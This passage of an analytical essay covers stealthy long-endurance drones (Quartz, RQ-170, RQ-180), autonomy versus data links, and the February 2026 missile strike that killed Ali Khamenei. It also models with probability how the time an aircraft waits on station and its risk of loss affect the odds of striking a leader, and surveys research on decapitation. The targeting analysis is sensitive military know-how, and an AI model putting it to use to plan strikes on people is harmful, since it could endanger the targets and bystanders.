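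Fixed sites are much easier targets for autonomous drones than people are, because a site will not have moved by the time the drones arrive. The Intercept's introduction to Gordon also mentions a reported Ukrainian plan to close Moscow's airports with around 1,000 autonomous drones a night, which would find their targets by comparing stored aerial images with the view below. Ukraine has not carried out the plan, and a mistake could kill passengers and airport staff.

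## Stealthy long-endurance aircraft and the value of waiting

A leader who comes into the open for a few minutes every couple of days is hard to attack unless an aircraft is already overhead. Since the 1980s the United States has worked on stealthy uncrewed aircraft that could keep watch inside defended airspace. It wanted them mainly to follow missile launchers and spy on nuclear sites, but they provide the best real-world evidence of what an aircraft gains by waiting. None of those in service is publicly known to carry weapons.

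### Quartz

By the mid-1980s the Soviet Union had long-range nuclear missiles that moved by road and rail. American satellites and the SR-71 spy plane could photograph a launcher as they passed over, but they couldn't stay to see where it went next. The Air Force, the CIA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, began a secret project for an aircraft that could stay overhead and follow the launchers. The project's cover name was the Advanced Airborne Reconnaissance System, and its best-known codename was Quartz.

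A Pentagon official acknowledged the Quartz project to the Senate in 1993, after it had ended. Most of the detail comes from *Air Force UAVs* (Ehrhard 2010), a history that draws on interviews with David Kier, the last programme manager. The aircraft would have taken off from the United States, flown to the Soviet Union at more than 70,000 feet and reportedly spent 40 hours on station. It was an early design for autonomous flight, because no pilot would have controlled it from moment to moment.

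Quartz would still have had a large data link. As Trevithick and Rogoway (2026) explain in *RQ-180’s Likely Role Over Iran Foreshadowed By Secret Cold War Stealth Drone*, planners meant Quartz to find the launchers, the Milstar satellites to help relay its pictures, and the B-2 bomber to attack. The aircraft could have flown itself, but its pictures would have been useless unless people received them while the launcher was still there.

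Air Force officials distrusted even the autonomous flight. According to Ehrhard, they reportedly insisted that the prototype carry a pilot and that the final design have room for a removable two-seat cockpit. Other sponsors added their own demands until the aircraft "had to do everything but milk the cow", as Kier put it. The price passed $1 billion per aircraft, with a reported plan to buy only eight. The agencies cancelled Quartz in December 1992, just before full-scale development. The usual explanation is the end of the Cold War, but Ehrhard points out that the B-2 and Milstar survived it. Unlike Quartz, each had the support of a powerful group inside the Air Force.

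Quartz was also too valuable to risk lightly, a problem with any aircraft of this kind. Long endurance and stealth made it large and expensive, and it carried secrets that an enemy could not be allowed to recover. One defence official told Ehrhard that if a Quartz had crashed, "we would have had to bomb it" to make sure nothing survived. Fear of such a loss will make an owner hesitate to send the aircraft where it would be most useful.

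### The RQ-170 over Abbottabad and Iran

The RQ-170 Sentinel is a smaller stealthy aircraft from Lockheed Martin. Observers spotted it at Kandahar, Afghanistan, in 2007, and the Air Force acknowledged it two years later. The U.S. Air Force's *RQ-170 Sentinel* (2009) fact sheet lists its role as reconnaissance and surveillance. The current version, Air Combat Command's *RQ-170 Sentinel*, calls it "remotely piloted" and places its operators at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. Neither mentions weapons, and Smithsonian Magazine describes the aircraft as unarmed. Officials have added little since, and Trevithick (2026), in *New Details About Secretive RQ-170 Sentinel Drone Squadron Shared With New Award*, notes that information rarely emerges about one of the two units known to fly it.

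The RQ-170's best-known mission was watching Osama bin Laden's compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. According to Popular Science's *Inside The New Stealth Arsenal*, an RQ-170 monitored the compound for months before the raid of May 2011 and sent live video of the raid to the White House. The town is close to sensitive military sites, and Pakistan watched the surrounding airspace carefully, but bin Laden apparently never knew the aircraft was there.

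Popular Science gives the RQ-170 an endurance of only about six hours. If that is right, months of surveillance must have required many separate flights, possibly with gaps between them, and the clearest success in watching a hidden leader came from an aircraft with less endurance than a Reaper. The RQ-170 could return repeatedly because Pakistan did not detect it, and people could study the video from each flight before the next.

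Navy SEALs on the ground, not the aircraft, killed bin Laden. The United States seems to have used the RQ-170 in a similar way in Venezuela early in 2026. An aviation enthusiast in Puerto Rico filmed one at the end of the US operation in Venezuela, though Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Mysterious Drone Sighting in Greece Leads to RQ-180 Speculation* says US officials never confirmed its role. However, a report that Trevithick and Rogoway cite says Lockheed Martin confirmed that the RQ-170 took part in the mission to capture President Nicolás Maduro.

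Iran captured an RQ-170 almost intact in 2011. Iranian officials said an electronic warfare unit had taken control of it. An Iranian engineer gave the fullest version of this account to the Christian Science Monitor, saying that Iran had cut the aircraft's data link and then misled its satellite navigation so that it landed in the wrong place. American officials said the operators had lost control of the aircraft and blamed a malfunction. Neither government has published enough evidence to settle the matter.

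Greater autonomy might not have saved the aircraft in either case. If Iran deceived its navigation, an aircraft flying without a link could have made the same mistake, and nobody in Nevada would have noticed that it was off course. It would have needed a way to navigate without satellites, which would help a remotely piloted aircraft just as much. If a part failed, the outcome would have depended on whether the onboard software could handle that fault.

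The loss gave Iran a chance to study the aircraft. Iran allegedly copied the design, and Israel reported shooting down one of the copies in February 2018, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *RQ-170 Sentinel*. Trevithick and Rogoway think Russia and China very probably got a chance to study the original too.

### The X-45A and X-47B

American tests in 2004 and 2005 showed that a stealthy uncrewed aircraft could attack as well as watch. Boeing's experimental X-45A hit a target with an inert satellite-guided bomb. Two X-45As also flew a simulated mission in which they attacked planned targets, then found and destroyed two threats that appeared without warning. *Thinking About the U.S. Military's Next-Generation UAS Force* (2013), a report for the Pentagon by the think tank Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, describes the tests. A human still approved the attack on at least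 one of the surprise threats, according to Tyler Rogoway's 2016 article for The War Zone, *The Alarming Case of the USAF's Mysteriously Missing Unmanned Combat Air Vehicles*.

The Pentagon closed the joint Air Force and Navy programme in 2006 and gave its money to the Navy, which spent it on Northrop Grumman's X-47B. In July 2013 an X-47B landed on an aircraft carrier with no human at the controls, and in 2015 one refuelled in mid-air autonomously. Both tasks require precise flying but don't involve choosing a target. The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments judged that the X-47B needed much less human control than other uncrewed aircraft of the time but was not fully autonomous.

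The Navy chose to develop the MQ-25, an uncrewed aircraft whose main job is to refuel others, rather than turn the X-47B into a bomber.

### The RQ-180 in Greece

The Air Force has never confirmed that the aircraft known as the RQ-180 exists. The name is a guess modelled on the RQ-170, and The Aviationist's *Lady of Larissa Flies Again* (2026) uses it only because nobody outside the programme knows the official name.

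On March 18, 2026, the Greek news site onlarissa.gr published pictures of a large dark flying wing over Larissa Air Base and identified it as a B-2 bomber. TWZ (2026) relayed the site's report that local people had first seen the aircraft at the end of the previous week. The aviation analyst Bill Sweetman ruled out the B-2 and the RQ-170 after comparing the shapes of their wings and tails with those in the pictures. Israel reportedly has a similar drone, the RA-01, but Sweetman saw no reason for Israel to fly it over Greece, in the opposite direction from Iran. He concluded that the aircraft was "more than likely" an RQ-180. US Central Command declined to discuss it.

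Clearer videos followed in April. Trevithick and Rogoway (2026), in *New Views Of Massive RQ-180 Stealth Drone Flying Over Greece*, point out two large camera windows under the body, angled to either side, and a bulge that could hold a radar. Those features are visible in the videos, but the wingspan of about 130 feet, working altitude above 60,000 feet and endurance of days that they also give are informed guesswork. Popular Science gave the same wingspan and altitude in 2015, but that is weak confirmation, because aviation writers follow one another's work and nobody outside the programme has measured the aircraft.

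Its purpose in Greece also has to be inferred. Unnamed sources told onlarissa.gr that it had landed with a technical problem, which would explain why such a secret aircraft arrived in daylight. Trevithick and Rogoway argue that it was probably helping to look for Iranian missile launchers, the modern equivalent of the Quartz mission. The timing makes that plausible, but the radar they expect it to carry tracks moving vehicles, which is much less useful for finding a particular person.

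### Why no armed version is known

Other countries are arming aircraft of this general kind. *China just showed off rare footage of its GJ-11 stealth combat drone* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a Chinese flying wing with internal weapons bays, built to hunt air defences alongside crewed fighters. Turkey received its first three Kizilelma jets in November 2026, according to *Turkish Kizilelma Fighter Drone Declared Operational* (Newdick, 2026), though they are meant for fighter missions rather than long waits over a capital. Technical difficulty is therefore a poor explanation for the apparent lack of an armed American version.

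The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments blamed money and institutional resistance. The Pentagon had cut its proposed annual spending on new uncrewed aircraft by nearly half in three years, and research suggested that officers preferred drones that helped crewed aircraft to drones that competed with them. Ehrhard shows that Air Force leaders often pursued drones eagerly, and he rejects the popular idea that the service's pilots blocked them to protect their jobs. But his account of the Quartz cockpit suggests at least some distrust of drones.

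Rogoway raised the possibility that an armed version already existed in secret. The Air Force left the joint programme in 2006, shortly before the RQ-170 appeared, and retired its F-117 stealth attack aircraft in 2008 without a known successor that could carry the same bombs into defended airspace. This is not direct evidence. No armed version has become public since 2016, but that doesn't prove much, because the Air Force still hasn't acknowledged the RQ-180, which reporters first described in 2013.

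A simpler explanation is that weapons would make a long-endurance spy aircraft worse at its job. Trevithick and Rogoway expect the RQ-180 to have no bay for heavy weapons, which would leave more room for fuel. Attacking would also reveal that the aircraft was there. *Uncrewed Combat Aerial Vehicles* (Hoffmann, 2025) argues that the flight home is often more dangerous than the flight in, because by then the defender is alert and knows roughly where the attacker is. It therefore makes sense for an aircraft that has watched unseen for a day to keep watching while something else attacks.

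That explains the RQ-180 fairly well but not the end of the X-45A, which Boeing built to attack. American interest in combining strike and reconnaissance in one aircraft may be returning. General Atomics is developing a flying wing for both, according to Trevithick (2026), in *General Atomics Developing Strike-Recon Flying Wing Called NextGen That Uses Hybrid-Electric Propulsion*.

### Where endurance comes from

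Removing the pilot frees the space and weight of a cockpit and means that fatigue no longer limits flight time. Rogoway wrote that uncrewed combat designs could generally fly two to four times as far from base as crewed fighters before turning back. Part of that advantage comes from their shape, since a flying wing that does not have to dogfight can be much more efficient than a fighter.

Remote crews working in shifts, like the Reaper's, also remove the limit set by fatigue. Autonomy further frees the aircraft from the data link and reduces the staff it needs. One operator supervised two X-45As, whereas a single Reaper needs a crew of two at any moment. However, autonomy mostly reduces the number of people needed to fly. If a commander still wants analysts to study the video and decide whether the man in the courtyard is the right one, those analysts have to work in shifts even when the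 aircraft flies itself.

Without a pilot on board, an aircraft's endurance depends mostly on its fuel, wings and engines. The RQ-170 and RQ-180 are both stealthy and uncrewed, but the RQ-170 reportedly flies for about six hours and the RQ-180 probably for days. Their most obvious difference is size, with wingspans of about 65 and 130 feet respectively. Software can choose an efficient route, but that can't make up for such a large difference in endurance.

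Mid-air refuelling can extend a flight, as the X-47B showed. It is less useful over a capital, because most tankers are large, vulnerable aircraft that have to stay well away from air defences. The waiting aircraft would have to leave its station to meet one, and the leader might appear while it was gone.

### A worked example

If a target is three hours' flight from base, an aircraft spends six hours travelling there and back. With 10 hours' endurance it has 4 hours on station, and with 40 hours' endurance it has 34. Quadrupling the endurance multiplies the time on station by eight and a half, which is a strong argument for a long-endurance aircraft when the base is far away.

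Suppose also that the leader appears at random, on average once every 48 hours. The chance of at least one appearance during T hours on station is then 1 − e^(−T/48), which is 8 percent for the 10-hour aircraft and 51 percent for the 40-hour one.

Now add a constant risk that air defences, a fault or an accident destroys the aircraft while it waits. If λ is the hourly rate of appearances and μ the hourly rate of losses, the chance that the leader appears before the aircraft is lost or has to leave is

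λ / (λ + μ) × (1 − e^(−(λ + μ)T)).

With λ at 1/48 and μ at 0.02 (2 percent an hour), the results are about 8 percent and 38 percent. The table extends the example to other risks and adds a hypothetical aircraft that never has to return to base.

| Hourly risk of loss | 4 hours on station | 34 hours on station | Unlimited endurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 51% | 100% |
| 0.2% | 8% | 49% | 91% |
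| 2% | 8% | 38% | 51% |
| 10% | 7% | 17% | 17% |
| 30% | 5% | 6% | 6% |

The leader appears about once every 48 hours. At a 2 percent hourly risk, the defenders destroy an aircraft about once every 50 hours, so even unlimited endurance gives only a 51 percent chance that the leader appears first. At 10 percent, endurance beyond 40 hours adds almost nothing to the chance. At 30 percent, the 40-hour aircraft does little better than the 10-hour one.

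Reapers over Iran in 2026 were lost at a rough estimate of one for every 20 days of patrol, or a risk of about 0.2 percent an hour. At that rate, waiting is well worth the risk, though the risk over an intact capital would be much higher. Stealth might lower it again, which would make the extra fuel worth carrying.

Long endurance also reduces the number of flights needed, which the table doesn't show. At 2 percent an hour, both aircraft see the leader about as often as they are lost, but the short-endurance one needs about 13 flights for each sighting and the long-endurance one fewer than three. If crossing the border is the most dangerous part of the trip, avoiding ten crossings could matter more than anything that happens on station. An air force with a nearby base and plenty of aircraft can send them in relays instead, though covering 34 hours would take nine 4-hour stays.

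The weakest part of the example is the assumption that the leader appears at random. A leader with a routine is easier to catch, and an attacker whose source knows the time of tomorrow's meeting doesn't need to wait 34 hours. A leader who suspects that an aircraft is overhead may stay indoors for a month. Waiting is most useful between these extremes, when the attacker knows the neighbourhood but not when the leader will appear.

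### Waiting without a link

A successful strike also requires a person or software to recognise the leader when they appear, and a longer wait gives both more chances to make a mistake. If software mistook a passer-by for the leader once every 100 hours on average, the chance of at least one false match would be 4 percent in 4 hours and 29 percent in 34 hours.

Human operators can use a long wait to become more certain of a target's identity. They can note who comes and goes, compare one day with the next, and ask a source on the ground whether they are watching the right man. Software could do some of this, but an aircraft without a data link can't receive the source's answer.

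Rogoway makes the strongest case for radio silence. In the simplest arrangement, an uncrewed aircraft turns off its communications before crossing the border, attacks, and restores contact only on the way out. This is sensible for a fixed target, and Rogoway compares the aircraft to a cruise missile that comes back. For targets that the aircraft would find by itself, Rogoway argues that a country fighting a major power would have bigger worries than accidentally hitting the wrong one. That argument may be defensible for strikes on air-defence vehicles, but not for strikes on leaders.

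An aircraft with a pilot on board can also keep radio silence, without the need for an autonomous weapon. According to Rogoway, the F-117 flew its combat missions without outside communication, and its pilot could still look at the target and decide whether to strike. But this put the pilot at risk, and the aircraft couldn't stay in the area nearly as long as a long-endurance drone.

David Deptula, who had watched the Predator video over Kandahar in 2001, wanted better links for future aircraft. "The number-one thing we need next is flawless communication," he told Popular Science. He said autonomous aircraft would be useful when an enemy jammed communications, but dismissed the idea of sending robots out for 24 hours and asking afterwards what had happened to their bombs.

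### Missiles and satellites instead

A weapon doesn't need to wait near its target if something else can watch the target. A missile strike killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in Tehran in February 2026. RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that missiles can now be both fast and precise, and that they can threaten hardened, high-value targets that are vulnerable only briefly.

A ballistic missile that averages 2 kilometres per second covers 1,000 kilometres in a little over eight minutes, while a cruise missile at 900 kilometres per hour takes about 67 minutes. Neither puts an aircraft or crew over the target city. If a trusted report arrives ten minutes into a leader's one-hour meeting, the ballistic missile arrives about 40 minutes before the meeting ends, but the cruise missile arrives after it is over.

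Cost often favours the missile too. Hoffmann treats the expected loss rate as decisive for a reusable aircraft, because one that rarely survives its first mission is in effect an expensive missile. If a missile costs an illustrative $2 million, a $10 million aircraft, the price the US Air Force wants for a Reaper successor, costs less per attack only if the chance of losing it is below 20 percent per flight, before counting fuel and maintenance. For a $30 million aircraft, the limit is about 7 percent. In the worked example, the 40-hour aircraft had a 37 percent chance of being lost before the leader appeared, without counting the flight home. Hoffmann notes that a reusable aircraft can make up some of the difference by hitting several targets in one flight, but a leadership strike has only one target.

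The comparison slightly understates the aircraft's value, because a missile can't search for a person. Satellites can do part of the searching without entering the country's airspace or risking capture. Their traditional weakness is that they pass over quickly and at predictable times, so a careful target can stay inside until they have gone. More satellites shorten the gaps between passes, and the United States has been moving more of its surveillance into space. Trevithick and Rogoway think this may have led the Pentagon to scale back the RQ-180. That would fit Ehrhard's finding that satellites and long-range missiles had been among the toughest competitors to Air Force drones for decades.

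Houston Cantwell, a retired general who flew Reapers, still sees a gap between the Reaper and the satellite that a stealthy drone can fill. Such a drone can look at a place from several angles, return at times the enemy can't predict and pick up radio signals from much closer than a satellite can. These are good reasons to use a stealthy aircraft for surveillance, but they don't require it to carry the weapon.

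The weapon itself needs to be overhead only when the leader will be gone before a missile fired from farther away could arrive. Even then, an unpowered bomb dropped from 60,000 feet takes at least a minute to fall, long enough for someone to walk to a car and be driven away. Using a powered missile or flying lower would shorten the delay, but flying lower would usually make the aircraft easier to detect.

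## The killing of Ali Khamenei, February 2026

On the morning of February 28, 2026, Israeli jets fired long-range missiles at a government compound in central Tehran and killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader since 1989. The attack opened the war in which the United States lost many Reapers. Khamenei's killing suggests that a strike on a leader in a defended capital does not require an autonomous aircraft. Pilots flew the jets and fired from far away, and no public account mentions an aircraft waiting overhead.

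### A meeting moved to the morning

Israeli and American officers had agreed to hit Khamenei and his closest advisers in the first barrage of the war. Israeli intelligence had followed the group's meetings for much of the past year, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran’s leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform* (2026). The group met almost every week, but in different places and with varying security. Officials had raised the idea of attacking one of these meetings before the 12-day war of June 2025, but put it aside because Iran's nuclear programme had priority.

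Israel and the United States changed the timing of the strikes at a late stage. *Israel, US launched strikes as Iranian leader met with inner circle* (Landay, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that a US source had expected the meeting on Saturday evening, but Israeli intelligence then detected one in the morning, and the two governments brought the strikes forward. *How CIA intelligence enabled the strike that killed Iran’s supreme leader* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in the Irish Times, gives the CIA more of the credit and says that the original plan was for a night attack. The two accounts are fairly consistent, since an attack timed for an evening meeting would have come after dark.

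President Donald Trump approved the American part of the operation at 3:38 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, just after midnight in Tehran. The order ended "No aborts. Good luck", according to Breaking Defense's *Caine* (2026). Liptak, Treene and colleagues report in *CIA closely watched Khamenei for months before fatal strikes in Iran* that intelligence officials had identified the morning meeting by then. The attackers therefore had at least nine hours' notice.

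Israeli military doctrine also requires two senior officers, working independently, to confirm with high certainty both that the target is at the location and who else is there. According to *Years of surveillance, minutes of execution* (Irish Times, 2026, reprinted from the Financial Times), intercepted signals showed that the meeting was on schedule, and the Americans also had a human source. Clinton's advisers had less reliable intelligence on bin Laden in May 1999.

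### Two hours and five minutes

The jets took off at about 6 a.m. Israeli time (7:30 in Tehran). Their missiles struck two hours and five minutes later, at about 9:40 Tehran time, according to the New York Times account in The Irish Times. The attack on the compound needed relatively few aircraft, although Israel sent about 200 jets against some 500 targets in its opening operation (Michigan Public, 2026).

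The United States had aircraft and missiles that could reach Tehran in minutes, but the war plan assigned the strikes on Iran's leaders to Israel, whose bases were two hours away. The longer flight mattered little because the attackers knew when the meeting would take place and could take off early enough to arrive during it.

The aircraft spent most of the two hours flying to the launch point. If the weapons were ballistic missiles fired from 1,000 kilometres away, they flew for only about eight minutes. The crews therefore probably had them on board for almost two hours after take-off, and a commander could have recalled the aircraft during that time. It is unclear whether "No aborts" applied to the Israeli pilots, since their own chief of staff had cleared them to attack in a separate note.

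### Where the accounts conflict

Accounts differ on when the attack took place. Mazaher Hosseini, the head of protocol in Khamenei's office, described it to clerics and commanders on March 12, and someone leaked a recording to The Telegraph. The Daily Observer's *Mojtaba Khamenei escaped death by seconds, leaked audio reveals* (2026), which reprints the story, gives the time as 9:32. The U.S. Air Force's *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'* puts the start of the American operation at 9:45. Liptak and colleagues write that the Israeli jets fired at about 6 a.m. Israeli time, more than two hours earlier than the other accounts, but the writers probably confused firing with take-off.

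The type of weapon is less certain. CP24's *Sparrows and ‘U.S.-made retribution’* (2026) relays reports in the Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times that F-15s fired munitions including the Blue Sparrow, an air-launched ballistic missile. Its Israeli maker first developed it as a practice target that imitated enemy missiles. The head of the French air force has put its range at 1,000 kilometres. The Jewish Chronicle's *The Iran war has been a showcase for new weapons systems* notes that no official had confirmed the missile's use, but that debris matching it had been found in western Iraq, along the probable flight path.

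ASL19's *How Was Ali Khamenei Killed?* examined satellite images and other public evidence from the first 24 hours but could not determine how he was killed. It considered missiles and 2,000-pound bombs dropped by F-35 stealth fighters, which would have had to fly much closer to Tehran. Long-range missiles seem more likely, given the debris and what officials told the New York Times. But the debris could have come from a missile aimed at one of the many other targets that morning.

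A former senior Israeli intelligence official told the Financial Times that the jets fired as many as 30 precision munitions at the complex. Hosseini said that three missiles hit the supreme leader's location. Both can be true, because the attack hit several buildings at once.

Khamenei's exact position is the hardest detail to establish. Trump said that the Iranians were meeting for breakfast, which is odd because it was Ramadan, when observant Muslims fast from dawn. The Telegraph reported that Khamenei and senior security officials had gathered for a meeting. The New York Times put the officials in one building and Khamenei in another nearby. A month later, Israeli officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Khamenei was with family members on an above-ground floor of his residence. Iranian state media placed him in his office and residential compound, according to The New Arab's *What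 we know about the US-Israeli killing of Iran's Supreme Leader* (2026). That description could fit any of the other versions.

The later Israeli account is probably the best of these, because its sources had more time to learn what happened and it explains why so many relatives died. But those sources were anonymous officials with an interest in making their intelligence look good. Hosseini's account of who was where deserves some weight, because he knew the compound and was not speaking for publication. His claim that Israel meant to wipe out the whole family is only his inference.

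### The dead

The strike killed Revolutionary Guards commander Mohammad Pakpour, defence minister Aziz Nasirzadeh, and Ali Shamkhani, a senior adviser who headed the defence council. It also killed Mohammad Shirazi, who ran Khamenei's military bureau. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the dead also included the head of the armed forces and at least a dozen other senior figures.

*'Thought they'd never be caught'* (Williams, 2026) lists four dead relatives of Khamenei: a daughter, a daughter-in-law, a son-in-law and an infant granddaughter. Accounts of the grandchildren vary. Hosseini said that Khamenei's son Mojtaba lost a son, who died with his mother, while other reports mention a daughter of Mojtaba's.

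There is no reliable public count of the guards, staff and neighbours killed at the compound. According to *Trump calls death of Ayatollah Ali Khamenei the ‘single greatest chance’* (Gambrell, Toropin and colleagues, 2026), the Iranian Red Crescent reported at least 201 deaths by that evening, but that figure covers attacks across the country.

Mojtaba survived because he had stepped into the garden shortly before a missile hit his home. He was injured, and Iran named him supreme leader about a week later. His escape exposes a weakness of firing at a building, since even an accurate missile can fail if the person inside steps out. Nothing in the public record suggests that the attackers knew he had moved. An aircraft with a camera overhead might have seen someone walk outside, but its crew or software would still have had to recognise him.

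### Silence, speed and waiting

Flying without a data link, which reduces the signals an aircraft gives off, would have helped little in this attack. If the missiles were Sparrows, the jets could have fired from beyond the reach of Iran's air defences, which Israel and the United States had already badly weakened in June 2025. American cyber and space units also disrupted Iran's ability to see and communicate just before the attack.

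The attackers needed surprise and achieved it by hiding the hour of the attack. Iran could hardly have missed the two American aircraft carriers and hundreds of aircraft gathering nearby. The Israeli military said it achieved "tactical surprise" by attacking in the morning rather than at night. Israel also interfered with mobile phones near the compound, which may have stopped a warning from reaching Khamenei's guards. Even if a warning had come after the missiles were launched, Khamenei would have had only minutes to act on it, whereas bin Laden may have had hours of warning in 1998.

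Reaction speed mattered even less. Removing half a second of satellite delay would have changed nothing, because Trump gave the order nine and a half hours before impact and the missiles flew for several minutes with the leaders apparently unaware.

Knowing the schedule also removed the need to wait. Suppose the attackers had known only that the group met once a week, and had sent an aircraft at a random time to watch until the next meeting. It would have waited 84 hours on average. If μ is its hourly risk of loss and it never had to return for fuel, its chance of surviving until the meeting is

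(1 − e^(−168μ)) / (168μ).

The chance is 29 percent if the risk is 2 percent an hour, and 85 percent if it is 0.2 percent. Losing an aircraft over Tehran before the war would also have warned the leaders. Knowing when to strike, the attackers could keep everything out of Iranian airspace until the last few minutes.

Supporters of autonomy can fairly object that this was an unusually easy opportunity. Khamenei was above ground in a well-known place, at a time his enemies knew. During the June 2025 war he reportedly used a bunker, and a person interviewed by the Financial Times said that Israel's bombs could not have reached him in either of his two bunkers. Trump claimed during that war to know where Khamenei was hiding. If he did, the obstacle was the bunker or a political decision, and a drone circling overhead could not have removed either. After this strike, however, leaders may well avoid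 regular meetings, which would give an attacker much less notice.

### If the meeting had broken up

The distance to the target matters more when the attacker has less notice. Suppose an attacker learns where a leader is only after the leader arrives, and that the leader could leave at any moment but stays another d minutes on average. The chance that the leader is still there when a weapon arrives t minutes later is e^(−t/d). The table compares a jet that has to take off from Israel, a missile fired from 1,000 kilometres away and a bomb dropped from directly overhead.

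| Average remaining stay | Jet from its base, 125 minutes | Missile from 1,000 km, 8 minutes | Bomb from overhead, 1 minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 50% | 96% | 99% |
| 1 hour | 12% | 88% | 98% |
| 10 minutes | Under 1% | 45% | 90% |
| 2 minutes | Under 1% | 2% | 61% |

If a meeting will last about another hour, having missiles ready at a launch point outside the defences helps an attacker far more than moving from there to a position overhead. Jets could wait at the launch point with tankers nearby and crews taking turns. Operators could also stay in contact with a drone more easily there than overhead, because it would be farther from the enemy's jammers. However, a Reaper could not carry a Blue Sparrow missile, which weighs 1,900 kilograms, slightly more than the Reaper's maximum weapons load.

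An aircraft overhead has a large advantage only when the leader is exposed for a few minutes. Even then, the figures overstate the advantage because they leave out the time people need to confirm the identification and approve the attack.

If the meeting had moved or ended during the first two hours on February 28, someone could have radioed the crews, who could have turned back or, if they had a new location in time, perhaps aimed elsewhere. If Khamenei had gone down to a bunker, the strike would probably have failed whatever aircraft Israel used. Hitting several buildings at once gave the attackers some protection against a move within the compound, but it also meant killing whoever else was in those buildings.

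After launch, only a missile that could receive new instructions would have helped. Israel apparently had such missiles in June 2025. A former senior officer told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Israel adjusted its strike on Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace force, as he moved from an office to a nearby apartment. Other officials said that missiles had changed course in flight to follow targets' movements. The officer had only been briefed on the operation, but if the account is right, a data link made it possible to hit a leader who was moving, which is nearly the opposite of what one would expect from the argument for autonomy. No public account says whether the missiles fired at Khamenei could also be redirected in flight.

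An autonomous aircraft overhead would have been useful in a narrower case, in which the leaders left in several cars and the aircraft had no data link. It would then have had to identify which car held Khamenei. The human source and intercepted signals that placed him at the compound might have revealed this, but only people elsewhere had access to them. Those people could have passed the information to a remotely piloted aircraft if its link still worked.

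In early March, Israel also bombed the Qom headquarters of the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, when dozens of members were expected to be inside. The strike destroyed the building, but the members had met online. An Israeli defence official said the aim had been to stop the meeting, not to kill them. If Israel did intend to kill them, an aircraft watching the entrance could have shown that few people had arrived.

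### Drones over Tehran

Israel's later attacks on Iranian commanders relied much more on aircraft that could wait in the air for a target. By late March, the Israeli military counted more than 250 senior officials killed after the opening strike. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the campaign mainly used air-to-surface missiles from fighter jets and drones, which had patrolled constantly since the first attacks crippled Iran's air defences. The newspaper does not report how many of the officials the drones killed.

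There is less evidence about particular leaders. Ali Larijani, Iran's top security official, died on March 17, when Israel found him with other officials at a hideout on the edge of Tehran. To Vima's *Israel Is Hunting Down Iranian Regime Members in Their Hideouts*, a reprint from the Wall Street Journal, says that a missile killed him but does not name the aircraft. The same night, after a tip from ordinary Iranians, Israel killed Gholamreza Soleimani, leader of the Basij militia, in a tent in a wooded part of the city. A drone may have carried out either attack, but the public accounts do not confirm this.

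Reports of drones attacking lower-ranking forces are much clearer. About two weeks into the war, Israel sent fleets of drones over Tehran and other areas to hit Basij checkpoints, killing two to four people at a time. According to Iran International (2026), an Israeli official told the Wall Street Journal that a Hermes drone had struck checkpoints in the capital after Israel vetted information from residents.

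The Israeli drones that reporters have described in detail had human crews. Fox News describes a commander, a pilot and an operator working together on the Heron, which can watch targets and carry out strikes. The Jerusalem Post calls the force that flew thousands of hours in the war "remotely piloted". These crews could evidently still use their data links over Iran, including Tehran.

They could do so partly because other attacks had weakened Iran's air defences. By March 2, Israel said it had attacked more than 200 Iranian air-defence systems, according to Janes. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The UAV-Enabled Anti-Air Defense Campaign in the Third Gulf War* (2026) finds that the campaign showed the value of drones for suppressing and destroying surface-to-air missiles, partly because they can send video and locations to other weapons over their data links.

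Iran's air defences were damaged but never entirely destroyed. Ynetnews' *Iran downs Israeli drones as fighter jets maneuver to evade air defenses* describes how Iran shot down several Israeli drones and forced fighter pilots to dodge missiles. Drones had become able to wait over Tehran with losses Israel would accept, much as American Reapers had elsewhere in Iran. Nobody has shown that the same drones could have waited there on February 27.

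Iran International describes an Israeli system of drones launched from a "mother ship" that makes extensive use of AI and can reportedly recognise faces. It does not identify its sources, and no official has confirmed the system. If the report is accurate, the system would bring the campaign closer to autonomous engagement, but an operator could still decide whether to attack after the software matched a face. The system also reportedly depended on Israel and the United States first winning control of the air, so it would be weak evidence that autonomy can replace air control.

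Four days before his death, Larijani walked through a rally in central Tehran in dark glasses and a black coat, while Israel was already flying drones over the city. The accounts do not explain why Israel did not strike him there. The crowd around him is a likely reason, though Israel may have learned of his appearance too late.

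## What killing leaders achieves and how nuclear states prepare for it

Israel's killing of Ali Khamenei and many other senior officials did not stop Iran from fighting. Political scientists have long argued about whether killing leaders weakens their organisations. Their statistics come almost entirely from terrorist and insurgent groups, none of which has nuclear weapons. A nuclear state can prepare for its leader's death in ways that make such an attack far more dangerous.

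### Counting the groups that survive

The best-known case against killing leaders is a 2009 study by Jenna Jordan. According to University of Chicago Magazine's *Rethinking the rolling heads*, Jordan examined 298 incidents between 1945 and 2004 in which a government killed or arrested a leader. She counted an incident as a success only if the group was then inactive for two years, which happened in 17 percent of cases. Groups that kept their leaders were more likely to collapse than groups that lost them, especially among large, old and religious organisations.

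Bryan Price, a US Army officer, came to the opposite conclusion in his 2012 paper *Targeting Top Terrorists*. He followed 207 terrorist groups from 1970 to 2008, by which time 131 had ended. He used a survival model to compare the rate at which existing groups ended after losing a leader with the rate for groups that had not lost one. Groups that lost a leader were 3.6 to 6.7 times as likely to end, depending on how long Price assumed the effect would last.

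The effect was weaker in older groups. In one of Price's models, losing a leader multiplies the rate at which groups end by e^(2.17 − 0.073a), where a is the group's age in years. The multiplier is about 8.8 for a new group, 4.2 after ten years and 2.0 after twenty. Price concludes that there may be no effect at all at about twenty years, presumably because the estimate for groups that old is too uncertain to show one. Al-Qaeda was roughly that old when US forces killed Osama bin Laden, so its survival is consistent with both Price's results and Jordan's.

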